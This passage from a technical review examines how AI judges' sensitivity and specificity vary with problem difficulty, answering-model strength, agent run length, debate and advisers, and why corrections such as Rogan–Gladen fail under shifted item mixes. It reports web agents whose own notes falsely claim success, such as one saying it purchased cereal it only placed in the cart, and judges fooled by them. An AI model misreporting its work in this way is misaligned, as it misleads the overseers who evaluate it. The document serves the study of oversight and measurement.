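specificity = 1 − (1 − p)/(m − 1)

because a wrong answer gets through only if the judge happens to make the same mistake. With ten options, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers sensitivity by 60 points but specificity only from 0.99 to 0.92. With three options the judge can end up worse than a guesser. If p is 0.1, sensitivity is 0.10, specificity is 0.55 and J is −0.35. Something like this did happen on the hard problems in ordinary-language reasoning, some of which have only three options. Balanced accuracy there fell below 0.5, so J was negative, which analysts who fit latent class models usually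 rule out by assumption.

Solving and comparing explains only part of how judges behave. Zhou and colleagues asked another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's own working whenever GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer. On hard problems it found mistakes in 39.1% of cases, so most false rejections lack this explanation. The imaginary judge is also far too strict. With ten options its specificity can never fall below 0.89, while real judges accept many more wrong answers than that allows, especially from strong models.

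To measure how much the answering model matters, the researchers compared specificity only on problems where each of the 15 models had given at least one wrong answer, and sensitivity only on problems where each had given at least one right answer. With stronger answering models, sensitivity rose slightly and specificity fell a lot. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Even if the judge had accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its J on that model's answers would have been 0.17.

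Weak models tend to make obvious mistakes. Asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge rejected this answer. Stronger models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently, so the result reads like a correct solution. GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors of arithmetic or fact, and missing conclusions, and found fewer of these flaws in answers from stronger models. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that the output of larger models is harder to criticise.

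The strength of the answering model also affects how to read the quartile results. Strong models rarely get easy questions wrong, so the wrong answers in the easiest quarter come disproportionately from weak models and should be easier to reject. Specificity still showed no trend, which suggests that something offsets this effect or that it is small in the pooled data. The correct answers to the hardest questions come mostly from strong models, whose correct answers judges accept slightly more readily. If every model had supplied equally many correct answers, sensitivity would probably have fallen more steeply with difficulty than it did.

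Zhou and colleagues got different results for two judges that reason at length before giving a verdict, Qwen3-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-32B-Thinking. Like the other judges, both had higher sensitivity on easier problems, but their specificity also improved as problems got easier, in all three subject areas. Their specificity still fell when the answering model was stronger, though less than it did for the other judges. Most newer judges reason this way, so both of their error rates probably depend on difficulty.

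The main findings also held in mathematics with a larger judge (Qwen3-235B), with two different prompts, and with a difficulty estimate that needs no answer key. These checks support the method, but the same team ran them all, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

A more capable judge often helps little, depending on how hard the problem is and how strong the model that answered it is. On problems of medium difficulty, a model's accuracy as a judge rose in proportion to its ability to solve the problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, extra ability improved accuracy little. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1, so being able to solve a problem isn't enough to spot someone else's mistake in it. When used to filter out wrong answers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B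 both helped little, and about equally, on very easy questions, on very hard ones, and on answers from strong models.

Variation in specificity can also hide differences between the models under review. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. GPT-4o was better at catching the weaker model's mistakes, which helps people get good answers at low cost but makes it harder to tell which model is better.

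### Long agent runs

When an AI agent operates a web browser, the judge reviews a whole run of clicks, typed text and page loads and decides whether the agent completed its task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) reports how three judges' sensitivity depended on the length of the run.

| Judge | Sensitivity on the shortest third of runs | Sensitivity on the longest third |
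|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, and they do not claim that length itself causes the drop. The underlying data are 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected for *AgentRewardBench*. Six experts labeled each run a success or a failure. The judge AER reads the agent's thoughts and actions and the final state of the page.

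In their main results, Lù and colleagues give a single sensitivity for each version of a judge. It was about 0.72 for AER, 0.80 to 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.78 to 0.86 for GPT-4o mini. The last two varied with whether the judge saw the final page as a screenshot or as text. Averages this high fit the table only if few of the successful runs were long. The rounded figures in the right-hand column would result if the judges recognised 8, 16 and 21 out of 44 successes, and 44 is the smallest total that fits all three. If that total is right, the 95% confidence intervals extend 11 to 15 points either way, so chance clearly doesn't explain drops of 40 to 66 points.

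One possible reason long runs are hard to judge is the kind of task the agent was doing. The benchmark WorkArena++ consists of workplace tasks with several sub-tasks, which presumably take longer. Experts passed 18.4% of the GPT-4o agent's runs on it, while the GPT-4o judge passed only 11.5%, so the judge's sensitivity on those runs was at most 0.63, even if every run it passed deserved to pass. On WebArena, a benchmark of more everyday websites, the same judge passed too many of the same agent's runs, 50.0% compared with the experts' 42.3%.

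The judge also sees a smaller share of the relevant work in long runs, because the final page shows the outcome of the last few steps and much of that work happened earlier. The longest group includes runs that hit a cap, and an agent that gets cut off may never state that it has finished.

Errors in the expert labels could account for a large part of the drop. If the 44 successes come from a third of the 1,302 runs, the experts marked only about 10% of long runs as successful. A second annotator who reviewed one agent's WebArena runs agreed with the first on 89.3% of them, about the rate expected if each independently mislabeled 6%. If the experts mislabeled 5% of the successful long runs and 5% of the failed ones, nearly half of the runs marked as successes would be failures, and a judge with a true sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.90 would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.51.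 That would explain most of the drop for GPT-4o mini, though not for AER. The true effect is probably smaller, because the annotators discussed ambiguous runs and many failures must have been obvious.

It is also unclear whether the judges lost the ability to tell good long runs from bad ones or just became stricter. A judge that reads forty steps of aimless work may come to expect failure, like the pathologists who expected abnormal smears from a referral clinic. Its sensitivity would then fall while its specificity rose. The comparison by length measures only sensitivity, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

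### Advisers, critics and persuasion

Agents also, in effect, argue their own case, because the judge reads the reasoning they wrote while working. Lù and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It put the cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" it. Another agent opened the wrong product page, described it in its notes as the right one, and also passed. The GPT-4o judge was particularly lenient toward the agent built on Qwen2.5-VL. On WebArena, it passed 52.6% of that agent's runs, while experts passed 33.3%, so it must have passed at least 29% of the runs that experts failed.

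Experiments with a lone adviser measure this kind of influence directly. In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges had higher sensitivity but much lower specificity with human advisers than with GPT-4. The odds that a judge accepted a correct answer were about 2.6 times as high with human advisers as with GPT-4, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 4.5 times as high. The more skilful advisers therefore made judges worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The smear test, by contrast, separated ill from healthy women better when the HPV test was positive.

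Persuasive skill is less of a problem when both sides have it. According to Carro and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that, in debates about a text only the debaters could see, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In such a debate, a skilful liar faces an equally skilful opponent who can quote the passage that refutes the lie.

In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, where the judge could see everything, the critic helped most by pointing out a flaw that the judge could check, such as an input on which a program fails. This is why adding a critic mainly raised specificity. Critics didn't help in the two pairings where they were about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In those pairings, the rate at which the judge checked the proposed answer also fell by tens of percentage points once it had a critic's opinion to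 read. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

The weakest results for debate come from questions that the advisers find hard. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level science and general-knowledge questions on which two strong models initially disagreed and at least one was right. With ordinary debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time. When the two models instead looked for the point causing their disagreement and could change their answers, the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%.

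The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the judges became more discerning. Jiang and colleagues model the judge's accuracy, leaving out small error terms, as

accuracy ≈ P(both advisers end up right) + P(they still disagree) × q

where q is the probability that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. If the advisers agree, the judge in this model nearly always goes along with them, whether or not they are right. On those items its sensitivity is near 1, its specificity is near 0 and its J is near 0. Accuracy can rise because the advisers bring more correct answers to the judge, with no change in the judge's own error rates. That is a perfectly good outcome for someone who wants correct answers, provided that the advisers are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume. It gives little protection against two advisers who share the same mistake.

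### What the judge already believes

The same argument can affect people differently depending on what they already believe. Carro and colleagues asked people about ten scientific and technological developments, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and grouped the participants by whether their general belief about the topic was true or false. Each person then answered a more specific question on the topic, read a debate or questioned a lone adviser, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 served as all the debaters and advisers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and answered again without discussing it with anyone, but they were only 92 of the 507 participants.

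| Format and starting belief | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Lone adviser, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Lone adviser, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

After a debate, J was 0.40 for people who had started with a true belief and −0.11 for those who had started with a false one. No change within a single group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

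The large gain among people with false beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because someone who forgot their first answer and tossed a coin would also go from 20% to 50% on average. For the whole group, 53 right answers out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The stronger evidence for debate is in who changed their mind. Of the 54 people who were wrong at first, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. With a lone adviser, 16 of 39 switched to the right answer and 18 of 41 to the wrong one. The lone adviser's arguments therefore changed people's minds about equally often in both directions, and left them more confident than those who had read a debate.

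Rahman and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2025 on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People gained more from debate in the later study, as Carro and colleagues note, but they were also less accurate to begin with.

Language models rarely hold false beliefs about such well-documented topics, so Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from the point of view of someone with either a true or a false belief. After a debate, it was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one. Its J was 0.87 in the true-belief half of the data and −0.84 in the false-belief half. Its average accuracy across both halves was 50.8%, about what guessing would give.

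Debate had moved the judge slightly further towards whichever belief it started with. A lone adviser moved it away from that belief, so its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. One would expect this of a judge that partly defers to whoever is talking. Some of this may be role play, because the instructions told the model to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and the model may have followed one instruction more than the other.

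Debate helped some models with no assigned belief and hurt others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop is not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too much weaker, and they interpret the 2024 study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* the same way. The results for people do not fit this interpretation easily, since people were presumably further behind the debaters than some of the models that debate made worse.

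### Telling items and judges apart

If one judge scores 60% and another 80%, the second may be better or may have had easier items. Researchers can tell which only if several judges assess the same items and each judge assesses many of them.

The human part of the study by Carro and colleagues can't separate a judge's ability from the difficulty of the question, because each person assessed one debate. People with false beliefs may be worse judges, or they may have been more common on topics where the truth is surprising and the question therefore harder. The table above doesn't show which. The model judges without assigned beliefs, however, all read debates on the same 100 subtopics, so when debate helps GPT-5.2 and hurts Gemma-3-4B, the difference is due to the judges.

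Zhou and colleagues have the best design for this purpose, since all 15 judges assessed answers from all 15 models. They can hold the judge fixed and vary the question or the answering model, or do the reverse. Their results show that swapping in a better judge makes a large difference on medium problems and little on hard ones, so no single number for judge quality describes the gap between two judges at every level of difficulty. They did not change the difficulty of a question while keeping everything else about it the same, so hard questions may also differ from easy ones in topic, length or format.

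Three judges assessed the same web-agent runs, and all three lost sensitivity on the long ones, so the cause must lie partly in the runs or their labels. The judges still differed in how much sensitivity they lost. Lù and colleagues ran AER on GPT-4o, so the gap between AER (0.182) and the plain GPT-4o judge (0.364) comes from the prompt and the form in which each judge receives the run.

Elasky and colleagues can isolate the effect of arguments because, within each pairing, they added a critic while keeping the questions, the answering model and the judge the same. Comparisons between their pairings are harder to interpret. For example, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-4B worked on different tasks, with different critics, and judged answers from different models. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of its logic puzzles by itself and gained 14 points from a critic, on a score that weights right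 and wrong answers equally. Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of its programming problems and gained nothing from a critic. Because of these differences, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation, that the critic has to be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, as a hypothesis supported by five cases.

An experiment could separate the effect of length from the effects of the factors that vary with it by showing judges longer and shorter versions of the same run. Ameur and colleagues have preregistered a similar test using different renderings of the same runs, but have not yet carried it out.

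## Applying one pair of error rates to a different mix of questions

People often measure an AI judge's error rates once and then rely on its verdicts alone. Experts label a few hundred items, the calibration set, and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels gives its sensitivity and specificity. The judge then rates thousands of further items, the target set, and a formula from epidemiology converts its acceptance rate into an estimate of how many answers are correct. The formula works if the judge errs at the same rates in both sets. That condition often fails because, as the experiments above found, the error rates vary with the difficulty of the question and the strength of the answering model.

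### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge's acceptance rate p, counting correct and wrong answers together, is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) = (1 − specificity) + θJ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this adjustment for medical screening, where the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of ill people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. Its example judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it accepts a share 0.3 + 0.6θ of the answers, where θ is the share that are correct. The acceptance rate overestimates θ when θ is below 75% and underestimates it when θ is above 75%. A model that is right half the time would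 score 60%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 87%.

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the inputs. Suppose experts label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure this judge's error rates, and half the target answers are correct. The variance formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval of about 9 points on either side of the corrected estimate, even if the judge rates an unlimited number of target answers.

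The formula can also give impossible answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flag rate of zero, the numerator is specificity − 1, so the estimated share of defects is zero or negative whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### When only the share of correct answers changes

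The calibration set doesn't need to have the same share of correct answers as the target. Suppose half the calibration answers and 80% of the target answers are correct, and in both sets the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. It accepts 78% of the target answers, and the correction returns exactly 80%. A simpler method would measure the judge's excess on the calibration set, where it accepted 60% of answers but only 50% were correct, and subtract those ten points from the target's 78%. The result, 68%, is wrong because the judge's net error depends on the share of answers that are correct. Lee and colleagues make this a main argument for Rogan–Gladen, which they show is unbiased under a shift between calibration and target that biases several rival methods.

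Their result requires the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the answer is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it. This is the constant-error assumption again, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) states it explicitly.

In practice, when the share of correct answers changes, the mix of easy and hard questions among them usually changes too. Suppose half the questions in a set are easy and half are hard, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 on the easy ones, and 0.60 and 0.65 on the hard ones. A weak model gets 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, or 50% overall. On its answers, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.70. A stronger model gets 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones right, or 80% overall. The judge accepts 71% of its answers, and correcting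 that figure with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the weak model's answers still gives 71%. The questions and the judge are the same, but hard questions supply 41% of the stronger model's correct answers, compared with 20% of the weak model's, and the judge often rejects correct answers to hard questions. The corrected scores therefore show an improvement of 21 points when the real improvement is 30.

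### When the item mix changes

Ameur and colleagues derive the size of this error. Let s₀ and t₀ be the judge's average sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set, with J₀ = s₀ + t₀ − 1, and let s\* and t\* be the averages in the target. The judge accepts θs\* + (1 − θ)(1 − t\*) of the target answers. Putting that acceptance rate into the correction along with s₀ and t₀, and subtracting the true θ, leaves the bias

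B = [θ(s\* − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t\*)] / J₀

The first term is negative when the target set's correct answers are harder to recognise than the calibration set's, and the second is positive when its wrong answers are more plausible. Both conditions usually hold when the target set is harder, so the terms partly cancel, by an amount that depends on θ.

We calibrate the judge from the last example on a set with 80% easy items and apply it to a target set with 30%. For simplicity, we assume that within each set, the share of easy items is the same among correct and wrong answers.

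| Items | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Calibration set, 80% easy | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Target, 30% easy | 0.705 | 0.725 | 0.43 |

If 60% of the target answers are correct, the judge accepts 53.3% of all target answers, and the corrected estimate is (0.533 + 0.85 − 1)/0.73 = 0.525. The two terms in the numerator of the bias are −0.105 and +0.050, so much of the error cancels. If 90% are correct, much less cancels, and the estimate is 0.70, a bias of −0.20. The bias is zero at θ = 0.42 and positive below that, so a model that is right 10% of the time gets an estimate of 0.23. Estimated differences between models on this target are 0.43/0.73, or 59%, of their true size.

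Labeling more items of the same kind would not help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict isn't a reliable fix either. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting raises the judge's accuracy on items it gets right more than half the time and lowers it on items it gets right less than half the time, so the bias can grow or shrink. With three independent runs per item, the bias of −0.20 above would become −0.17, but repeated runs of one model are far from independent.

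Data that Crayton (2026) published in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* show how much the choice of calibration items can matter. An automatic scorer looked for unsupported claims in models' answers about invented films, cities and scientists. One audit deliberately included many difficult responses, and another balanced the models and prompts. From the published counts, the scorer's sensitivity was 0.66 in the difficult audit and 0.97 in the balanced one, with specificities of 0.86 and 0.89. It flagged 48% of the balanced responses. Correcting that figure with the rates from the difficult audit gives 66%, while the reference labels put the true share at 43%, so the correction would have done far more harm than good. (The reference labels came from another language model, so they contain errors of their own.)

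Researchers apply one pair of error rates to quite different material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, and corrected its verdicts with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. It applied these rates to pairs of two humans, a human and an AI, and two AIs. For two AIs, the raw rate of agreement was about 20%, and the correction hardly changed it. For pairs that included a human, the raw rate was only 5 to 8%. A raw rate of 5% corrects to 2.1%, but if specificity on those pairs were 95%, it would correct to zero. The paper's main conclusions hold with or without the correction, but that doesn't show whether the three kinds of pair share the same error rates.

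### Reversed rankings

Changing the mix of items can reverse a ranking of oversight methods even when the answer key is perfect and nobody applies a correction. Suppose judges using method A are right on 90% of easy items and 70% of hard ones, and judges using method B are right on 97% of easy items and 60% of hard ones.

| Share of easy items | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.860 | 0.896 |
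| 30% | 0.760 | 0.711 |

The order changes when 59% of the questions are easy. Both rankings are right for their own question sets, so it would be a mistake to choose B based on the first row and then use it on the harder questions for which people most need oversight.

Rankings of the models under review can flip too. If model a is better than model b, the corrected order is wrong whenever b's bias exceeds a's by more than the true gap between them. Small differences can be enough. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and a new version of a product that raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. If the judge is 3 points less sensitive to the new version's good outputs, the new version's acceptance rate is 0.25 points lower than the old version's.

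Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents whose runs differed in features that affected the judge's error rates. They gave the correction the exact average error rates of the calibration set, so all the remaining error came from applying those rates to a different mix of runs. The largest bias for any agent was 0.245, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time, and the correction ranked all four agents correctly in none of the 250 simulations. Because the simulation was only partly based on real data and they chose how much the agents differed, it shows how badly the method can fail but is little evidence of how often it does. For real agents, they cite the earlier analysis of web-agent runs mentioned above, which left out one agent at a time and corrected its score with error rates from the others. The resulting biases ranged from −0.186 to +0.097.

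Fiedler reports an actual reversal in the ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with a shared pair of error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. A second judge made the same mistake on a smaller scale. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, which would have exposed the problem here. On mathematics questions, though, J didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet the correction still turned a near tie into a clear lead for Qwen.

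*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports the largest real test, which compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions of coding agents. The agents worked on 250 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether a patch works, and three judge models read the patches. When Li corrected the judges' verdicts on the newer versions with error rates from the older ones, the average error in the estimated improvement rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

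Correcting for the judge's error rates can make a comparison between two versions less accurate. Let D be the true improvement and δ the part of the judged difference caused by changes in the judge's error rates. The uncorrected comparison is off by δ − (1 − J)D, where J is the value for the old version, and the corrected one is off by δ/J. The correction therefore removes the shrinkage, (1 − J)D, which is small when the versions are close, but enlarges δ. It also divides the noise in the estimated error rates by J, which probably accounts for some of the 19.5 points.

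### Correcting each kind of item separately

If the trouble comes from averaging over easy and hard items, an obvious response is to stop averaging. Ameur and colleagues let the error rates depend on recorded features x, such as the length of a run or the type of task. The analyst estimates the judge's sensitivity s(x) and specificity t(x) for each kind of item from the calibration set, measures its acceptance rate p(x) on target items of that kind, and computes

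θ = average over the target items of [p(x) + t(x) − 1] / J(x)

In the running example with θ = 0.6, the judge accepts 61% of the easy target answers and 50% of the hard ones. The corrected estimates are (0.61 + 0.90 − 1)/0.85 and (0.50 + 0.65 − 1)/0.25, and both equal 0.6. The second is more sensitive to sampling error because dividing by 0.25 multiplies any error in the acceptance rate by four. With 100 hard items, the acceptance rate has a standard error of 5 points, which becomes 20 points after the correction.

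The method needs expert labels for both correct and wrong answers of every kind that occurs in the target. To see how many labels that takes, Ameur and colleagues divided runs by length, task family and number of tool calls into 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 cells, and counted a cell as covered if it had at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. For the other cells, their estimator used pooled rates.

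| Calibration labels | Share of target runs in covered cells | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 0.188 |
| 1,200 | 42% | 0.158 |
| 2,400 | 64% | 0.119 |
| 4,800 | 81% | 0.077 |

Even with 4,800 labels, the average error is almost 8 points. Coarser cells would need fewer labels, but each cell would again mix easier and harder items.

A second requirement is that the judge treats every agent alike on items with the same features and the same truth. Li tested this with the task itself as the feature, and all three judges failed. On the same task, they accepted a failed patch more often when it came from a more capable agent. In a follow-up with eight configurations of a different coding agent, OpenHands, the correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges catch fewer of the strong models' mistakes.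 Correcting for difficulty alone would therefore still give biased results when the answering model changes.

Faulty tests could explain part of Li's result. Suppose the tests wrongly fail 5% of working patches, and the judge accepts 90% of working patches and 30% of broken ones, whichever agent wrote them. If an agent solves 40% of the tasks, about 3% of its failed patches actually work, and the judge's false acceptance rate appears to be 32%. If an agent solves 75%, about 13% of its failed patches work, and the rate appears to be 38%. Li notes that the tests are noisy and that an independent human review of the patches is still to come.

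### Checking a random sample of the target

Having experts label a random sample of the target items is the more dependable remedy, because it doesn't require assuming that error rates measured elsewhere still apply. Ameur and colleagues recommend an estimator called augmented inverse-probability weighting, which works as follows.

1. Give every target item a known probability φ of going to an expert, for example 12%, and draw the sample.
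2. Use the labeled items to build a model that predicts, from an item's features and the judge's verdict, the probability m that its answer is correct. The prediction for an item must never use that item's own label.
3. Record m as the score of every item that no expert checked.
4. For a checked item with label y (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), record m + (y − m)/φ instead.
5. Average the scores.

The weight 1/φ makes each checked item represent the unchecked ones too. For example, a wrong answer that the model rates at 0.7 scores 0.7 if unchecked and 0.7 − 0.7/0.12, or about −5.13, if checked. Weighted by their probabilities of 88% and 12%, the two scores average exactly 0, which is the true label. The average equals the true label for any m, so a bad prediction model or a bad judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate. In the 48-cell test, this estimator had an average error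 of 0.018 to 0.020 with a 12% sample. In the simulation with four agents, its largest bias was below 0.003.

Ameur and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind that 12%, so the amounts of labeling are hard to compare directly. But 500 labels from a random sample, with no judge, would give an average error of about 0.018, so the audit probably used at most 500 labels, fewer than the smallest calibration set in the table contains.

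Statisticians know a closely related family of methods as prediction-powered inference. In its basic form, the analyst takes the judge's acceptance rate on all items and subtracts its average error in the labeled sample. In the running example, the judge accepts 53.3% of the answers when 60% are correct, so a random sample shows it to be 6.7 points too low on average, and adding these back gives 60%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this with a tuned version, which starts from the share of correct answers in the labeled sample and adjusts it by

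λ × (acceptance rate on the unlabeled items − acceptance rate on the labeled items)

The analyst chooses λ to minimize the variance, so an uninformative judge gets a λ near zero. Rogan–Gladen has no such safeguard, because it divides by J however small J is. In simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

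This advantage requires the labeled items to be a random sample of the target. Labels from another model or question set can reintroduce the kind of error in the earlier example, where the simpler method gave 68% instead of 80%. Rogan–Gladen is still the better choice when the labels come from elsewhere and the constant-error assumption holds.

A random audit also shows how little a weak judge contributes. With 100 labels in the running example, the experts' answers alone give a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.053 for the basic prediction-powered estimate and 0.044 for the tuned one. Adding which items are easy to the prediction model lowers this only to 0.042, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the hard items, where J is 0.25. Chen and colleagues also used real data on people's choices between two chatbots' answers. With expert-style labels for 10% of each set, or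 41 to 49 comparisons, the tuned method gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. By the textbook formula, the labels alone would have given intervals about 0.25 wide, so the judges, with J's between 0.14 and 0.46, added practically nothing.

The judge's verdicts help even less when comparing two versions of an agent, because both versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the few tasks where their results differ can distinguish them, so the judge has to be right about those. Li found that with 80 labeled tasks, the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference between versions by only 5%.

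A team can use a small audit to test whether its old calibration still works, instead of re-estimating everything. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses labels from one system to convert a judge's scores into predicted quality. It then labels a small sample from each new system and tests whether the prediction errors average zero. The old conversion passed this test on a near-copy of the original system, a more expensive model, and a model with a different prompt. It failed on a system built to be unhelpful, whose quality it overstated by 0.31. That failure was easy to catch, but a small sample could miss a bias of a few points, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. The reference labels also came from a language model, GPT-5.

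Li points out that rerunning the judge on an old labeled set detects changes in the judge but doesn't show how it handles new outputs, so it can't replace such a test. Schultzberg adds that the checks have to continue after a team starts to rely on the judge. If the team runs further tests only in doubtful cases, it stops collecting evidence about the decisions it makes based on the judge alone, so a random fraction of those should get a full test too.

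Continual checking can mislead analysts if they stop as soon as the interval looks decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which the analyst recomputed ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The intervals contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated inspection did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

### Bounds without new labels

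When nobody can label target items, an analyst may still be able to rule out some values of θ. Suppose the analyst in the running example knows the judge's rates on easy and hard items but not the target's item mix, which may differ between correct and wrong answers. Sensitivity must then lie between 0.60 and 0.95 and specificity between 0.65 and 0.90. Given an acceptance rate of 53.3%, θ is lowest if all the correct answers are easy and all the wrong ones hard, and highest in the opposite case. The resulting range, 0.31 to 0.87, contains the true value of 0.6 but is too wide for most purposes.

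The range is much narrower if the analyst can sort the target items by kind and the calibration set covers most of the kinds. Ameur and colleagues correct the covered part as before, then get the lower bound by assuming every answer in the uncovered part is wrong and the upper bound by assuming every one is right. In their example, the covered items contribute 0.445 to θ and 20% of the target is uncovered, so θ lies between 0.445 and 0.645. The true value was 0.525, while applying the judge's error rates on short runs to the long ones gave 0.431, which is outside the range. The bounds still depend on the judge having the same error rates for every agent within each covered kind of item.

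A panel of three judges can replace the calibration set if the judges' errors are conditionally independent. If the errors are only approximately independent, the panel can still give bounds on θ. In another example, where the true θ was 0.525, assuming independence gave an estimate of 0.502. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597. The amount to allow for has to come from human labels on other items or from an outside argument.

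Given only bounds on each model's score, an analyst can safely rank one model above another only if the first model's entire range lies above the second's. Ranking models by the middle of each range can still put them in the wrong order. In 1,000 simulations where the middles were off by 0.025 in alternating directions, this method never got the full order right.

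## How hidden difficulty distorts a latent class model

The basic latent class model assumes that judges agree only because they all respond to the truth. But judges who struggle with the same items also make mistakes on them together, so they agree more often than the truth alone would explain. The basic model attributes this extra agreement to skill.

### Why errors cluster on hard items

Consider two judges and only the correct answers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the judges' chances of accepting a given answer, high for an easy item and lower for a hard one. Suppose the judges decide independently on each item, so both accept it with probability s₁s₂. Over all correct answers, the probability that both accept is then the average of s₁s₂, whereas conditional independence requires the product of the two separate averages. The difference is a covariance:

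Cov(verdict 1, verdict 2 | correct) = E[s₁s₂] − E[s₁]E[s₂] = Cov(s₁, s₂ | correct)

For wrong answers, the covariance of two judges' verdicts equals the covariance of their item-level specificities. It is zero if either judge does equally well on every item, and positive if the judges tend to find the same items hard.

For example, suppose two judges each accept 95% of the easy correct answers and 55% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Both accept 90.25% of the easy answers and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 60.25% overall. If their sensitivity were a constant 75%, both would accept only 56.25%, so the covariance of their verdicts is 0.04. If judge 1 rejects a correct answer, the answer is probably hard, so the chance that judge 2 also rejects it rises from 25% to 41%, even though neither judge has influenced the other.

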